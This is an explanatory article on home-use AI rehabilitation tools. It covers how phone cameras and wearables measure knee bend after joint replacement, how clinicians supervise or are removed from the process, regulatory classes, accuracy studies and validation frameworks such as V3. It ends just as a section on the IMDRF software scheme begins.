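# Home-use AI tools that measure patients and guide them without a clinician: validation, safety and regulation

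## What the tools do and what a clinician would otherwise do

A home measurement tool is software, with or without its own sensor, that estimates something about a patient's body or function outside a clinic. Some tools measure blood pressure or heart rhythm with a cuff or a watch. Others use a phone camera to track how a person moves. Many then advise the patient to measure again, try a harder exercise, rest or call a doctor. In a clinic, a trained person reviews the reading before giving advice. When the tool is used at home, that person may see the reading days later, only when the software raises an alert, or not at all.

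Suppose a patient had a knee replacement two weeks ago. She props her phone on a chair, sits side-on to the camera and bends the new knee as far as it will go. An app estimates the bend at 85 degrees and displays an instruction to move on to harder exercises, repeat this week's or stop.

The patient is invented, but tools with these features exist. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service, the NHS, on which treatments are worth paying for. NICE's *Digital platforms to support rehabilitation before and after primary elective hip* (2025) describes sixteen products of this general kind, based largely on information from their makers. One of them, mymobility, uses the phone's camera to measure how far the knee moves after surgery. Another, Sword Thrive, comes with a tablet whose camera tracks repetitions, range and quality of movement.

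### Five links from camera to patient

The route from the camera to the patient's next exercise has five links:

1. Sensor data: the video frames of the leg as it bends.
2. Estimate: software locates the hip, knee and ankle in each frame, a technique called pose estimation, and draws one line along the thigh and one along the shin. The bend is 180 degrees minus the angle between those lines at the knee, so a straight leg scores zero.
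3. Interpretation: software compares the 85 degrees with last week's figure, a surgeon's target or a typical recovery curve, and sorts it as on course, behind or worrying.
4. Instruction: a rule or a model turns that category into "progress", "repeat" or "stop".
5. Patient action: she does the exercises on the screen, or does twice as many, or gives up because it hurts.

If the phone is badly placed, or the software misplaces a joint, the measured angle will be wrong, and everything that depends on it may be too. The advice can also be wrong when the measurement is right. A knee that bends to 85 degrees may also be hot and swollen, which a camera set up to find joints does not detect, and "progress" would then be bad advice. Even good advice can cause harm if the patient misunderstands it. A study that tests only the estimate therefore cannot show whether the instruction is right.

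### What a physiotherapist does along the way

Before measuring anything, a physiotherapist decides who should exercise alone. Under NICE's *Joint replacement (primary)* (2020), the guideline for NHS care, a physiotherapist or occupational therapist starts rehabilitation within 24 hours of surgery, and a member of the therapy team advises the patient on exercising at home before they leave hospital. NICE recommends supervised sessions for people who struggle with daily activities, who have a lasting impairment with specific needs, or who find that exercising alone is not meeting their goals. It asks clinicians to consider supervision for people with cognitive impairment.

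An app that anyone can download does not screen out unsuitable patients unless its maker builds in a check. Researchers also screen participants. *Design and Development of Rehabi, a mHealth Telerehabilitation Platform* describes a pilot of a camera-based system with 14 joint replacement patients, five of them with new knees. The pilot accepted only people at least six weeks past surgery, so the patient in the example, at two weeks, would not have qualified. It also excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, severe other illness or physical limits that might make taking part unsafe.

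A therapist usually measures a joint's angle with a goniometer, a protractor with two long arms that lie along the thigh and the shin. *The Potential of Computer Vision-Based Marker-Less Human Motion Analysis for Rehabilitation* (Hellsten, Karlsson and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which hand readings differed from the true angle by 1 to 7 degrees. A decent camera system might be as accurate, but a therapist who doubts a reading can feel for the joint, move the instrument and measure again.

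The tools differ more from a clinician in interpretation than in measurement. Hellsten and colleagues describe physiotherapy as a process that starts with an interview and a clinical examination and leads to a diagnosis, a goal and a plan. A therapist who has been through it can interpret the 85 degrees using what they know about the patient. The number means different things in a patient who bends smoothly, one who winces from 60 degrees onward, and one who hitches her hip to get there. Therapists call this last pattern compensation, which means borrowing movement from another part of the body. The therapist can change the plan on the spot, then watch the patient try the new exercise and correct it. Hellsten and colleagues warn that a patient exercising in front of a machine can perform movements wrongly, and that this can do harm, especially after surgery.

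The therapist also watches for medical problems, even when the appointment is about exercise. Experts who advised on NICE's *Digital platforms to support preparation before and rehabilitation after primary elective hip* (2026), draft guidance on the same sixteen products, estimated that acute surgical and medical complications occur in 1% to 2% of cases. They said it is more common for rehabilitation needs to increase after surgery. In its minimum standards for community muscle and joint services, NHS England expects providers to have a system for recognising red flags, the signs of an urgent condition, and to see patients referred after recent surgery within two weeks.

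Software can ask about the same signs, and many of the sixteen products do. The danger is false reassurance, where someone who needs care or should stop gets a normal or "safe to continue" output. Low complication rates make this failure easy to miss. At a complication rate of 1% to 2%, an app that displayed "on course" to every patient would be right about acute complications for at least 98% of them.

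All of this assumes that a physiotherapist is present, but often there isn't one. NICE's experts estimated that around half of NHS patients with a total knee replacement, and 90% of those with a total hip replacement, get information for managing their own recovery but no face-to-face physiotherapy. This is largely deliberate. When NICE wrote its guideline, the evidence suggested that self-directed and supervised rehabilitation are similarly effective after hip or knee replacement, and supervision costs much more. Drawing on its members' own experience, the committee added that exercising alone works for most people if the therapy team gives advice and, where needed, continuing support.

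About half of knee patients would otherwise get a leaflet or an exercise video, and the app may well be better than either. But the app could wrongly tell a patient that their knee is fine, which a leaflet cannot do because it does not assess the knee. A worried patient with a leaflet still has reason to phone the clinic. NICE's committee was concerned that digital platforms could reduce contact with professionals, so that complications might go unnoticed. Most of the studies it looked at did not report adverse events, so it had little data on whether this happens.

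### Where the clinician stands

Makers and health services can place the clinician in three positions: reviewing every output, responding to exceptions, or outside the process altogether.

Strict review of every output is the hardest kind of oversight to find. BPMpathway, which combines a wearable motion sensor with an app and a clinician's dashboard, comes fairly close. According to NICE, health professionals set the exercise thresholds, review pain, movement and adherence data remotely, and adjust the plan. But the sensor also gives the patient live feedback during each exercise, and the scheduled reviews are commonly around 6 and 12 weeks after surgery, so nobody checks the coaching from one repetition to the next. Sword Thrive works similarly. Physiotherapists employed by the company oversee progress using data that AI has collated.

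With review by exception, the software runs the programme and alerts a human when something looks wrong. moveUP automatically adapts its video exercises to the patient's reported progress, effort and symptoms, and flags people who seem to need a professional. RecovryAI has designed a prescribed chat assistant for recovery after surgery on the same principle, though MPO Magazine reported in May 2026 that it had not yet obtained US authorisation. Escalation means handing a case from the software to a human who can act on it. Review by exception depends almost entirely on the rule that triggers escalation, because a patient whose problem does not trigger it looks the same on an alerts list as a patient who is doing well.

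Flok Health, a company in Cambridge, England, has gone furthest in removing the clinician. *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (Digital Health, 2025) reported that its software is allowed to assess people with back pain, treat them through weekly video appointments and discharge them, all without human supervision. Patients with more complex symptoms first see a member of Flok's clinical team, who approves digital treatment or sends them elsewhere. *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (Edinburgh BioQuarter) reports that more than 98% of Flok's patients have an entirely automated pathway. By June 2026 the service was open to more than 2.4 million patients in eleven NHS areas, and the company planned to launch hip and knee services within the year, according to *Flok Health raises $12.5M to scale an AI physiotherapist* (The Next Web, 2026).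 The same article noted that Flok's results so far cover back pain, and that a missed red flag matters more when no human reviews the decision.

Of the sixteen joint replacement products that NICE lists, only two, moveUP and mymobility, adjust the programme fully automatically. Four combine automatic changes with changes by a health professional. In three, both the professional and the patient can adjust the programme, and in six only the professional can. The remaining product makes no adjustments.

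Use is unsupervised when no clinician checks the reading or the advice before the patient acts on it, wherever the patient is. *Whoop tests wearable platform in joint replacement recovery* (Reuter, 2026) describes a 12-week pilot in which the wearables company Whoop and its partner Kinomatic combine body data with extra support between visits. If the pilot goes to plan, patients at home will have more human contact. The same product can also be used both with and without supervision. A BPMpathway patient is supervised on the day a physiotherapist resets her exercise threshold and unsupervised the next morning, when she follows the sensor's live feedback.

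### Some regulatory vocabulary

A product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a condition. This intended use, as stated by the maker, largely decides how the law treats the product. Camera software intended to guide patients after surgery would fall under device law, but the same software need not if it is intended to count a gym-goer's squats.

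Regulators sort devices into risk classes, broadly by how much harm a failure could do. The European Union's classes are I (the lowest), IIa, IIb and III; the United States has I, II and III. Premarket review is an assessment by a regulator or an authorised body before a product goes on sale. In the EU, makers of most class I devices declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules, while devices in class IIa and above need assessment by an outside body. A CE mark is the maker's sign that a device complies with EU law, and UKCA is the British equivalent.

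Postmarket monitoring is the work makers and regulators do after a device's release to find faults and act on them. In the UK, NICE tells health professionals to use the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's Yellow Card scheme to report every problem with a device used in treatment.

The table lists six products with their classes, their main source of information, and who or what changes the patient's programme. The details come from NICE and, for Flok Health, Digital Health.

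| Product | Main input | Who changes the programme | Device status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPMpathway | Wearable motion sensor | Health professional | Class I |
| Sword Thrive | Tablet camera | Company physiotherapist | Class IIa under the current EU regulation, class I under the older directive |
| mymobility | Phone camera, activity and walking data | Software | Class I |
| moveUP | Patient's own reports, optional wearable | Software | Class IIa |
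| Physitrack | Patient's own reports | Health professional | Not classed as a device |
| Flok Health (back pain) | Symptoms and video appointments | Software | Class IIa |

A tool's regulatory class is a poor guide to how much the software does by itself. mymobility, which measures the knee with a camera and adjusts the programme automatically, is in the same class as BPMpathway, where a professional controls the plan. Sword Thrive's class depends on which generation of EU law applies. British rules are likely to change too, because the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (2026).

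### The argument from access

The main argument for these tools is that there are too few therapists. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2025) estimated that in 2022 the US had 12,070 fewer full-time physical therapists than it needed, a gap of 5.2%. It forecast that the gap would reach 8.2% in 2027 and narrow to 3.3% by 2037. As a professional association, APTA has an interest in such numbers, and part of the estimate rests on a survey of its own members. Members reported that where practices could not see everyone who asked, new patients waited 27 days on average. That figure covers all kinds of patients, but for someone with a new knee it would be a large part of the recovery, since moveUP's standard programme after knee replacement lasts 8 to 12 weeks.

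Patients can use an app at any hour and far from a clinic, and NICE thinks such platforms could reduce regional differences in access to physiotherapy. They could also exclude people who lack a suitable phone, have poor sight or hearing, or cannot read the instructions. NICE's patient experts said that helping often falls to carers.

The case for these tools is currently weakest on adherence, meaning whether patients keep doing their exercises. The limited evidence NICE's committee saw suggested low compliance with the platforms, and Hellsten and colleagues note that the absence of a therapist can reduce motivation. Reminders and visible progress ought to help, and NICE accepts that they may keep people motivated.

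The shortage is a better reason to give software to people who would otherwise get a leaflet than to take therapists away from people who have them. Patients and carers who gave evidence to NICE strongly opposed replacing face-to-face physiotherapy for those who need it. The tools also may not relieve the shortage. NICE warns that the platforms could increase demand for physiotherapy by identifying more people who need to see someone in person.

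## How accurately a phone or wearable measures the body at home

In two studies from 2026, software using a single phone camera estimated the bend of a moving knee with an average error of about 7 to 9 degrees. *Validation of Single-Camera MediaPipe BlazePose for Knee Joint Angle Measurement* (Yue, Gu and Yu, 2026) tested squats and standing up from a chair. *Camera-Based Home Rehabilitation Exercise Monitoring* (Zhao, 2026) tested shallow squats. Both studied healthy adults under controlled conditions. Errors are probably larger in a patient's living room, but neither study tested this.

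These figures describe technical accuracy, which is how closely a tool's output matches a reference measurement of the same quantity. Whether 7 degrees is accurate enough depends on the decision the reading is used to make.

### From video frame to joint angle

Most of the systems in these studies use MediaPipe Pose, free software from Google. As Zhao describes it, a detector first finds the person in a video frame, and a second model then estimates the positions of 33 landmarks, including the hips, knees and ankles. Developers train such models on images with the joints already marked. The software locates joints by how the body looks, so anything that changes the body's appearance, such as a long skirt, can make the estimates less accurate.

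Each landmark comes with a visibility score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the joint is to be in plain view. An app can use the score to discard doubtful frames, but a high score does not mean that the position is right. In *Markerless On-Device Detection of Compensatory Movement Patterns in Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exercises* (2026), Pavlikov, Petrosyan and colleagues found that when a joint leaves the picture, MediaPipe still estimates its position and gives a score close to 1. They therefore checked whether each joint lay inside the picture and discarded frames where it did not. Neither this check nor the visibility score detects a joint that is in the picture but marked in the wrong place.

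Ordinary phone video does not directly record depth, so some tools work only with the flat image and others estimate a three-dimensional skeleton from it. Hu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Effective evaluation of HGcnMLP method for markerless 3D pose estimation*, used one network to locate the joints in the image, each with a confidence score, and a second to convert them into three-dimensional positions. They then scaled the skeleton to the measured length of each participant's lower legs. Depth is still an informed guess, because different poses can produce the same flat image.

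Either way, the software gets the angle from two vectors, arrows running from the joint along the limb on each side. *An Accessible AI-Assisted Rehabilitation System for Guided Upper Limb Therapy* (Hou, Khan and Rahman, 2025) sets out the calculation for the arm, and the same method works for the knee. The patient with the new knee sits side-on to her phone. The picture is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and positions are measured from its top left corner. The software places her hip at (600, 500), her knee at (1000, 500) and her ankle at (1035, 900).

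1. Subtract the knee's position from the hip's to get the thigh vector, (−400, 0). Subtract it from the ankle's to get the shin vector, (35, 400).
2. Multiply the matching parts and add them: (−400 × 35) + (0 × 400) = −14,000. This is the dot product.
3. Find the length of each vector with Pythagoras' theorem. The thigh is 400 pixels long and the shin about 401.5, and multiplying them gives about 160,600.
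4. Divide −14,000 by 160,600 to get −0.087, which is the cosine of the angle at the knee. That angle is 95 degrees.
5. Subtract it from 180 to get the bend, 85 degrees.

If the software placed the ankle 35 pixels too far back, directly below the knee, it would measure the knee bend as 90 degrees. On a shin 40 centimetres long, that is an error of 3.5 centimetres.

A programming mistake can reduce accuracy just as much. MediaPipe reports positions as fractions of the picture's width and height, and in a wide picture a tenth of the width is longer than a tenth of the height. Software that doesn't convert these fractions back to a common scale gets 87 degrees in this example instead of 85, and the error can be much larger for limbs that lie diagonally. Pavlikov and colleagues had to correct this mistake in their own system and calculated that it could make their measures vary by up to 24 to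 36 degrees between pictures of different shapes.

Wearables measure the joint angle with inertial measurement units, small sensors that record acceleration and rotation. With one sensor on each side of a joint, software can calculate how far one part of the body has turned relative to the other. Furniture and poor light do not affect the measurement, but the patient has to put the sensors on and calibrate them. Researchers trust these sensors enough to test cameras against them. *Estimation of the Knee Joint with Single-Camera Smartphone* (Russo, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2026) tested a smartphone camera this way with 27 healthy volunteers. Because such a comparison uses the sensors as the reference, it cannot show how accurate they are when a patient puts them on at home.

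### Measures of error

A tool's error is its reading minus the reference reading. Researchers summarise these errors in several ways, some of which make the tool look more accurate than others do.

- **Mean absolute error** is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.
- **Root mean square error** is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a figure well above the mean absolute error points to a few very bad readings.
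- **Bias and limits of agreement** come from a method named after the statisticians Bland and Altman. The bias is the average error with plus and minus signs kept. The limits are the bias plus and minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the errors, and about 95% of errors should fall between them.
- **The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC)** is the share of all the variation in the readings that comes from real differences between the things measured. A perfect tool scores 1. Yue and colleagues follow a common convention that calls 0.75 to 0.90 good and anything above 0.90 excellent.

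Studies also report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which shows only whether two sets of readings rise and fall together. Suppose a laboratory system measures five knees at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 degrees, and a phone gives 77, 80, 87, 90 and 96. The correlation is 0.99, nearly perfect, even though the phone reads 5 to 7 degrees too high every time. The bias and mean absolute error are both 6 degrees, the root mean square error is 6.1, and the limits of agreement run from about 4 to 8.

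The version of the ICC that suits this problem counts a constant offset as error. The variance is 60 between knees, 17.9 from the offset and 0.5 left over, which totals 78.4, so the ICC is 60 ÷ 78.4, or 0.77.

But the ICC can mislead too. If the five errors stay the same but the knee angles are more spread out, with laboratory readings of 10, 40, 70, 100 and 130 degrees, the ICC rises to 0.99 even though the phone is no more accurate. A researcher can therefore get an excellent ICC by pooling nearly straight knees with deeply bent ones.

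This happened in Yue and colleagues' data. They pooled squats, standing up from a chair and standing on one leg, and got a correlation of 0.987 and an ICC of 0.982, but the same pooled readings had a bias of 5 degrees and limits of agreement from −11 to +22 degrees. When they analysed the movements separately, the ICC was 0.77 for squats, 0.63 for standing up and 0.14 for standing on one leg. Every knee is nearly straight when standing on one leg, so even modest errors are large compared with the real differences. The researchers treat the separate figures as the main result and warn against relying on the pooled one.

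### Knee angles under good conditions

Yue and colleagues filmed 15 people aged 20 to 22 with an iPhone 17 Pro on a tripod two metres away. The participants stood barefoot against a plain wall, in tight dark trousers. Two trained raters marked the joints by hand in the video, and the researchers compared the raters' angles with those MediaPipe software produced from the same video. MediaPipe's mean absolute error was 7.1 degrees for squats and 6.7 degrees for standing up. It overestimated the bend by about 6 degrees on average in both movements.

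They also measured participants' knees while they sat still, which is closer to the example of the patient on her chair. An assessor used a goniometer to set each knee to 30, 60, 90 or 120 degrees, then removed the goniometer and filmed the leg. On average, the software's readings were 11 degrees too high at 30 degrees, 10 too high at 60, 5 too low at 90 and 11 too low at 120. Some of this error may be because participants moved after the goniometer was removed.

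An error that changes with the angle is a particular problem in rehabilitation because it distorts measurements of progress. On those averages, a knee that improved from 60 to 90 degrees would appear to have gained only about 15 degrees. Subtracting a fixed number would not fix this, and in the squats, at around 130 degrees, the software's readings were too high again.

Individual readings were less reliable than the averages suggest. At 90 degrees the mean absolute error was 7.5 degrees, but a few very large errors raised the root mean square error to 18 degrees. The limits of agreement ran from −39 to +30 degrees, so an app that relied on a single reading could badly misjudge a knee's angle.

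The results for moving knees also leave out readings to which the software gave low confidence scores. In 33 of 210 cases (16%) the score was below 0.3, and Yue and colleagues counted these as failures to measure. They chose that cut-off during the analysis rather than beforehand. Including the failures raised the root mean square error for squats from 9 degrees to 25. An app that discards doubtful readings will therefore look much more accurate than one that doesn't, but it will sometimes give the patient no reading.

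Zhao tested an iPhone 13 on five healthy adults against Qualisys, a laboratory system whose infrared cameras track reflective markers on the body. In shallow squats, the mean absolute error for the knee was 8.7 degrees during the movement but 4.5 degrees over the whole recording, which included time spent preparing and standing still. A maker could accurately advertise either number. The average error also ranged from 5.3 degrees in one participant to 11.9 in another.

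Patients are the most relevant people to test, and *Design and Development of Rehabi, a mHealth Telerehabilitation Platform* reports accuracy for its 14 patients with new hips or knees. An operator held a tablet 2.5 metres away while the patients bent their joints, sitting or lying down, and specialist doctors measured the same joints with a goniometer. The ICC for knee bend was 0.80, which is considered good. But for the patients with new knees, the limits of agreement ran from −13 to +15 degrees, so a knee at 85 degrees could plausibly read anything from about 70 to 100. Across all participants' knees, the limits were wider, at roughly 18 degrees in one direction and 28 in the other. The paper gives two different figures for the average bias in that larger group, 4.9 and 2.2 degrees.

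For comparison, Pavlikov and colleagues put the typical error of a clinician using a goniometer at 3 to 4 degrees. On this evidence, the camera is usually less accurate, and its bad readings are off by much more.

### Trunk, arms and whole movements

Cameras measure the angle of the trunk more accurately. Zhao found mean errors of 1.1 degrees for sideways tilt when participants stood on one leg, 1.9 degrees for forward lean in shallow squats and 3.3 degrees for forward lean when they stood up from a chair. This is probably because the trunk usually stays in view and is long, so a small error in locating the shoulder or hip changes its angle less.

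Raising an arm sideways while facing the camera is also a favourable case, because the arm moves across the picture rather than toward the camera. Pavlikov and colleagues tested ten healthy adults, comparing wearable sensors with a webcam system that ran entirely in a browser on the participant's own laptop, and found a mean absolute error of 2.2 degrees. The webcam system overestimated the angle by about 4%, so the error grew as the arm rose, and no participant's arm was tested above roughly 62 degrees on average. The researchers aligned the two recordings afterwards and smoothed them using later frames, which a live app cannot do. They expect a few extra degrees of error while the arm is moving in live use.

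Rotation is harder to measure because the shoulder and elbow hardly move in the picture when a person turns the upper arm about its own length. Hou and colleagues' system infers the rotation from how long the forearm appears. Pavlikov and colleagues cite a study of everyday arm movements in which a single camera had a root mean square error of about 8 degrees for raising the shoulder and 21 for rotating it.

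Some tools also try to detect compensation, such as leaning the trunk to help lift a weak arm. To test this, Pavlikov and colleagues asked 18 healthy volunteers to raise their arms correctly and then with five deliberate faults. Two clinicians labelled all 621 repetitions without knowing which fault the volunteer had been asked to show. The researchers scored the software with F1, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of real faults it caught. Out of a perfect score of 1, the software averaged 0.75 against one clinician and 0.72 against the other.

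The webcam system came close to the clinicians on trunk lean and head tilt. It was weakest on a hitched shoulder, because the shoulder also rises in a normal arm raise and a front view cannot fully separate the two. Scores for individual volunteers ranged from 0.38 to 0.96. The clinicians themselves gave identical labels for only 77% of repetitions. These results are respectable for a laptop and a webcam, but the volunteers acted out the faults, and a patient who leans because the arm is weak may move quite differently from a volunteer told to lean.

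Other tools reduce a whole exercise to one score. *Smartphone-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Accessible Rehabilitation* (Cunha, Maçães and Amorim, 2025) compared phone scores with scores from a laboratory Qualisys system, both on a scale from 0 to 100, for 15 participants doing two exercises. With the better of two scaling methods, the average gap was between 13 and 32 points, depending on the exercise and the part of the body. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.51. They were negative for the shoulder, so a higher phone score tended to go with a lower laboratory score.

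The phone score reflected how closely the joints followed a health professional's demonstration, while the laboratory score reflected range of motion with and without guidance, so the camera may not be the main reason the two disagreed. Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous test would compare the same quantity in both systems. Until someone runs that test, there is little reason to trust such a phone score as a measure of how well a patient moved.

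| Study | Participants | Reference | Movement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 15 healthy adults | Joints marked by hand in the video | Squat; standing up | Mean 7.1°; 6.7° at the knee |
| Yue and colleagues | Same 15 | Positions set with a goniometer | Seated knee held still | Mean 10.0° |
| Zhao | 5 healthy adults | Qualisys | Shallow squat | Mean 8.7° at the knee |
| Zhao | Same 5 | Qualisys | Trunk lean in three exercises | Mean 1.1° to 3.3° |
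| Pavlikov and colleagues | 10 healthy adults | Wearable sensors | Raising an arm sideways | Mean 2.2° |
| *Rehabi* | 14 patients with new hips or knees | Goniometer | Knee bend, sitting or lying | Limits −13° to +15° in patients with new knees |
| Cunha and colleagues | 15 participants | Score based on Qualisys | Two exercises | Mean 13 to 32 points out of 100 |

Several of these reference measurements are less strict tests of the camera than they appear. Zhao projected the three-dimensional laboratory data onto the plane the camera was facing, and Pavlikov and colleagues did the same with their sensor data. Yue and colleagues' raters worked from the flat video. These comparisons are a fair test of whether the software finds the joints, but they cannot reveal errors that arise when a limb moves toward or away from the camera.

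### From the laboratory to the living room

Camera angle is probably the most important thing that changes at home. Suppose the patient lies on her bed with her knee pointing at the ceiling and bent to 85 degrees, and her phone stands 30 degrees away from a true side view. Horizontal distances in the picture shrink by 13% and vertical ones stay the same. If her thigh and shin are equally long, a two-dimensional calculation then gives about 93 degrees. The same misplaced phone would add less than 1 degree in the sitting position of the earlier example. The error therefore depends on the exercise as well as the phone's position, and an app cannot correct it without knowing how the patient is turned relative to the camera.

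Yue, Zhao and Pavlikov, each with colleagues, fixed the camera angle for each exercise, so none of them measured how changing the angle affects accuracy. Pavlikov and colleagues cite a study of arm reach in which a single camera agreed closely with a laboratory system from the front and less closely as it moved to the side.

Zhao varied the distance and lighting. Compared with recordings at the standard three metres in normal light, the average knee error in shallow squats was 1.2 degrees higher at two metres and 1.1 degrees lower at four. It was 1.2 degrees higher in low light and almost the same with no lighting. Each comparison uses two to six matched pairs of recordings, and the uncertainty range for every difference includes zero. The results are mildly reassuring about distance and lighting, but there are too few recordings to rule out an effect of a few degrees.

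Zhao also checked whether the error stayed the same when participants repeated an exercise. For the knee, it changed by an average of 1.7 degrees between recordings in one session and 3.0 degrees between days. Such changes can look like improvement or decline, whereas an app that always read 6 degrees too high could still track progress.

Yue and colleagues found weaker but more worrying evidence on the same point. Four of their participants returned after about 25 days, and the difference between the software's measurements and those from hand-marked video on the first visit barely predicted the difference on the second. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is evidence against calibrating an app once and trusting it from then on.

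None of the three studies tested loose clothing, furniture or a cluttered background. They also did not separately test occlusion, where an object or another part of the body hides a joint. Yue and colleagues tried to prevent occlusion by telling most participants to keep the raised leg from hiding the standing one. Patients at home will not always do this, and a bed or chair arm can easily cover a hip.

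The effect of phone choice on accuracy is also largely untested. Yue and Zhao each used a single iPhone model. Pavlikov and colleagues measured their software's speed on six laptops (22 to 30 frames per second) but did not compare accuracy between cameras. The tablet in the *Rehabi* pilot recorded only 15 to 20 frames per second, which could matter for fast movements but probably matters little for a slow bend.

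Hou and colleagues had 13 healthy adults use their system at home to test whether the participants' movements improved. They checked the accuracy of the system's angle measurements separately, with five volunteers who lined up their arms with marks on a wall in a quiet, well-lit room.

In Yue and colleagues' study, which took place in a controlled room, the software failed to get a confident reading in 2% of attempts by the first six participants and in about a quarter of attempts by the other nine, although the phone had not changed. The researchers could not find the cause, partly because they had not fully recorded the lighting, camera position and clothing. A patient at home would have little chance of finding the cause of such a problem, so the app would have to detect it.

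### Patients unlike the people tested

Most participants in these studies were young and healthy. Hellstén, Arokoski and colleagues measured hips and knees in 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 33 (*Reliability and validity of computer vision‐based markerless human pose estimation*, 2025), and Pavlikov and colleagues' volunteers were aged 18 to 32. Rode, Willi and colleagues note that researchers have not tested single-camera methods extensively in patients, and set out to do so for the elbow (*Validation of markerless human pose estimation methods for clinical assessment*, 2026). Zhao draws a similar conclusion from reviews from 2022 and 2023, which found the technology promising but possibly too inaccurate for precise clinical decisions.

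According to Pavlikov and colleagues, developers train models that estimate joint positions mostly on people without disabilities. When a patient moves unusually after a stroke or has an unusually shaped limb, the software may therefore pick the wrong point, and the joint's estimated position can suddenly jump.

**Stroke.** Pavlikov and colleagues cite a study that used webcams to detect shoulder compensation in stroke survivors. The software was right 92% to 95% of the time when its training data included the people being tested, and about 70% of the time when it did not. The training data for a home app will nearly always exclude a new user, so the lower figure is the more realistic estimate for home use.

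The evidence is more encouraging for arthritis. Yue and colleagues cite a study that compared a smartphone system with laboratory motion capture in people with knee osteoarthritis. The limits of agreement for knee bend stayed within the thresholds that the study's researchers had set. *Reliability and validity of OpenPose for measuring HKA angle* also tested patients with knee osteoarthritis, but it used X-rays as the reference and measured how straight the leg looks from the front rather than how far the knee bends.

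**Walking aids.** Hu and colleagues recruited 12 patients with osteoarthritis or muscle loss, and accepted people who walked with an aid. But they compared the phone with a laboratory system on only two people, both healthy. They measured the patients with the phone alone, so the study cannot show whether a stick or frame in the picture makes the angles less accurate.

**Amputation.** Pavlikov and colleagues' software needs both arms in view, and they state that it does not cover people with a missing arm. If a person is missing a leg, MediaPipe may report a position for an ankle that does not exist, because it returns the same set of 33 landmarks for each person it detects. A tool for amputees would need its own accuracy study.

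Pavlikov and colleagues designed their measures to depend as little as possible on body size, but they did not record participants' height, weight or limb length, so they could not check whether this worked. Zhao's study had too few participants to tell whether errors were related to build. In Yue and colleagues' study, three of the 15 participants accounted for 22 of the 33 failed readings, and the software failed in 11 of 14 attempts for one of them. The cause is unknown, and could be build, clothing or something else. An app with a low average error may still hardly work for some people, which only results for each participant would show.

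## Why an accurate measurement is not yet a clinically valid one

Suppose the app correctly measured that a patient's new knee bends to 85 degrees two weeks after surgery. She still would not know whether the knee is ready for harder exercises. To find that out, researchers have to follow patients with different readings and see how they do.

### The V3 framework

*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) splits the evidence for a digital measurement into the three steps in its title. Its main audience is researchers who use wearables in clinical trials, but the framework is meant for anyone who relies on such measurements.

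**Verification** checks that the sensor and software work to specification. Engineers set the acceptable limits in advance and test on a bench before anyone tries the tool on people. They might put a motion sensor on a machine that shakes at a known acceleration and check whether its output is close to that value, stays close over time and matches the output of other sensors of the same model. For the knee app, they would check that every supported phone delivers undistorted frames at the expected rate. The app's maker may find this hard to do alone. Goldsack and colleagues note that companies often keep the earliest sensor data to themselves, partly to protect their algorithms.

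**Analytical validation** tests whether the algorithm turns sensor data into a correct measurement in the intended users. It needs participants, a fixed way of collecting the data and a reference measurement for comparison. The knee-angle studies described earlier are analytical validations, although most tested healthy adults. A proper analytical validation of the knee app would film people in the first weeks after a knee replacement, using the setup the app tells them to use at home.

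**Clinical validation** tests whether a measurement identifies or predicts a meaningful clinical state in the intended patients and use. For the knee app, researchers might record how far each patient's knee bends at two weeks, let patients move on to harder exercises, and see whether those below 90 degrees have more pain, swelling or setbacks than those above. If the two groups do equally well, 90 degrees is a poor pass mark, however accurately the app measures the bend.

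A tool can pass one step of evaluation and fail the next. Goldsack and colleagues give the example of a wearable that measures walking speed. Its sensor may record acceleration accurately, and its algorithm may match a clinic's timing system, but researchers must still test separately whether walking speed predicts dementia in older people.

When a software update changes the algorithm, the new algorithm needs its own analytical validation. If the sensor has not changed, researchers can run it on old sensor data. For a camera app, that means keeping patients' videos, which some patients may not want.

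In 2025 some of the same researchers added a fourth component, usability validation, which tests whether the intended users can operate the tool easily and correctly. Their paper, *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability* (Bakker, Barge and colleagues, 2025), gives two examples of problems with devices whose sensors could have passed every bench test. In a study of Parkinson's disease, half the participants had no tremor classification data because someone had accidentally switched off a permission on the device. In the other example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, recalled a blood glucose monitor that could switch its unit of measurement when the user changed the battery.

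The FDA adopted nearly the same steps in August 2026, in *Key Considerations for the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures*. The paper covers measurements used as outcomes in clinical trials, not consumer apps, but its main example applies well to them too. A wearable records acceleration, and software converts it into steps and groups the steps into bouts of continuous walking. Developers verify the acceleration measurements and any associated AI algorithm, then validate the step count against a reference in people with heart disease. Finally, they have to show that the length of a walking bout reflects something that matters to those patients.

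The FDA lists several ways to show this last point. The measurement might match patients' or clinicians' assessments of the condition, stay stable when nobody reports a change, distinguish groups whose disease differs in severity, or change when patients report getting better or worse. Researchers could run all of these checks on the knee app with a few hundred patients and a questionnaire.

Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, advises developers to decide which aspect of health they want to understand before they consider the sensor (*FDA Weighs in on the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures*). Camera apps for the knee seem to have started with the sensor. They display the knee's angle because a phone can measure it, but the patient probably cares more about using stairs, sleeping and getting out of a chair.

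### The international regulators' scheme

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, sets out its own scheme for software with a medical purpose in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). Like V3, it has three parts, and two of the names are the same in both schemes, which causes some confusion.

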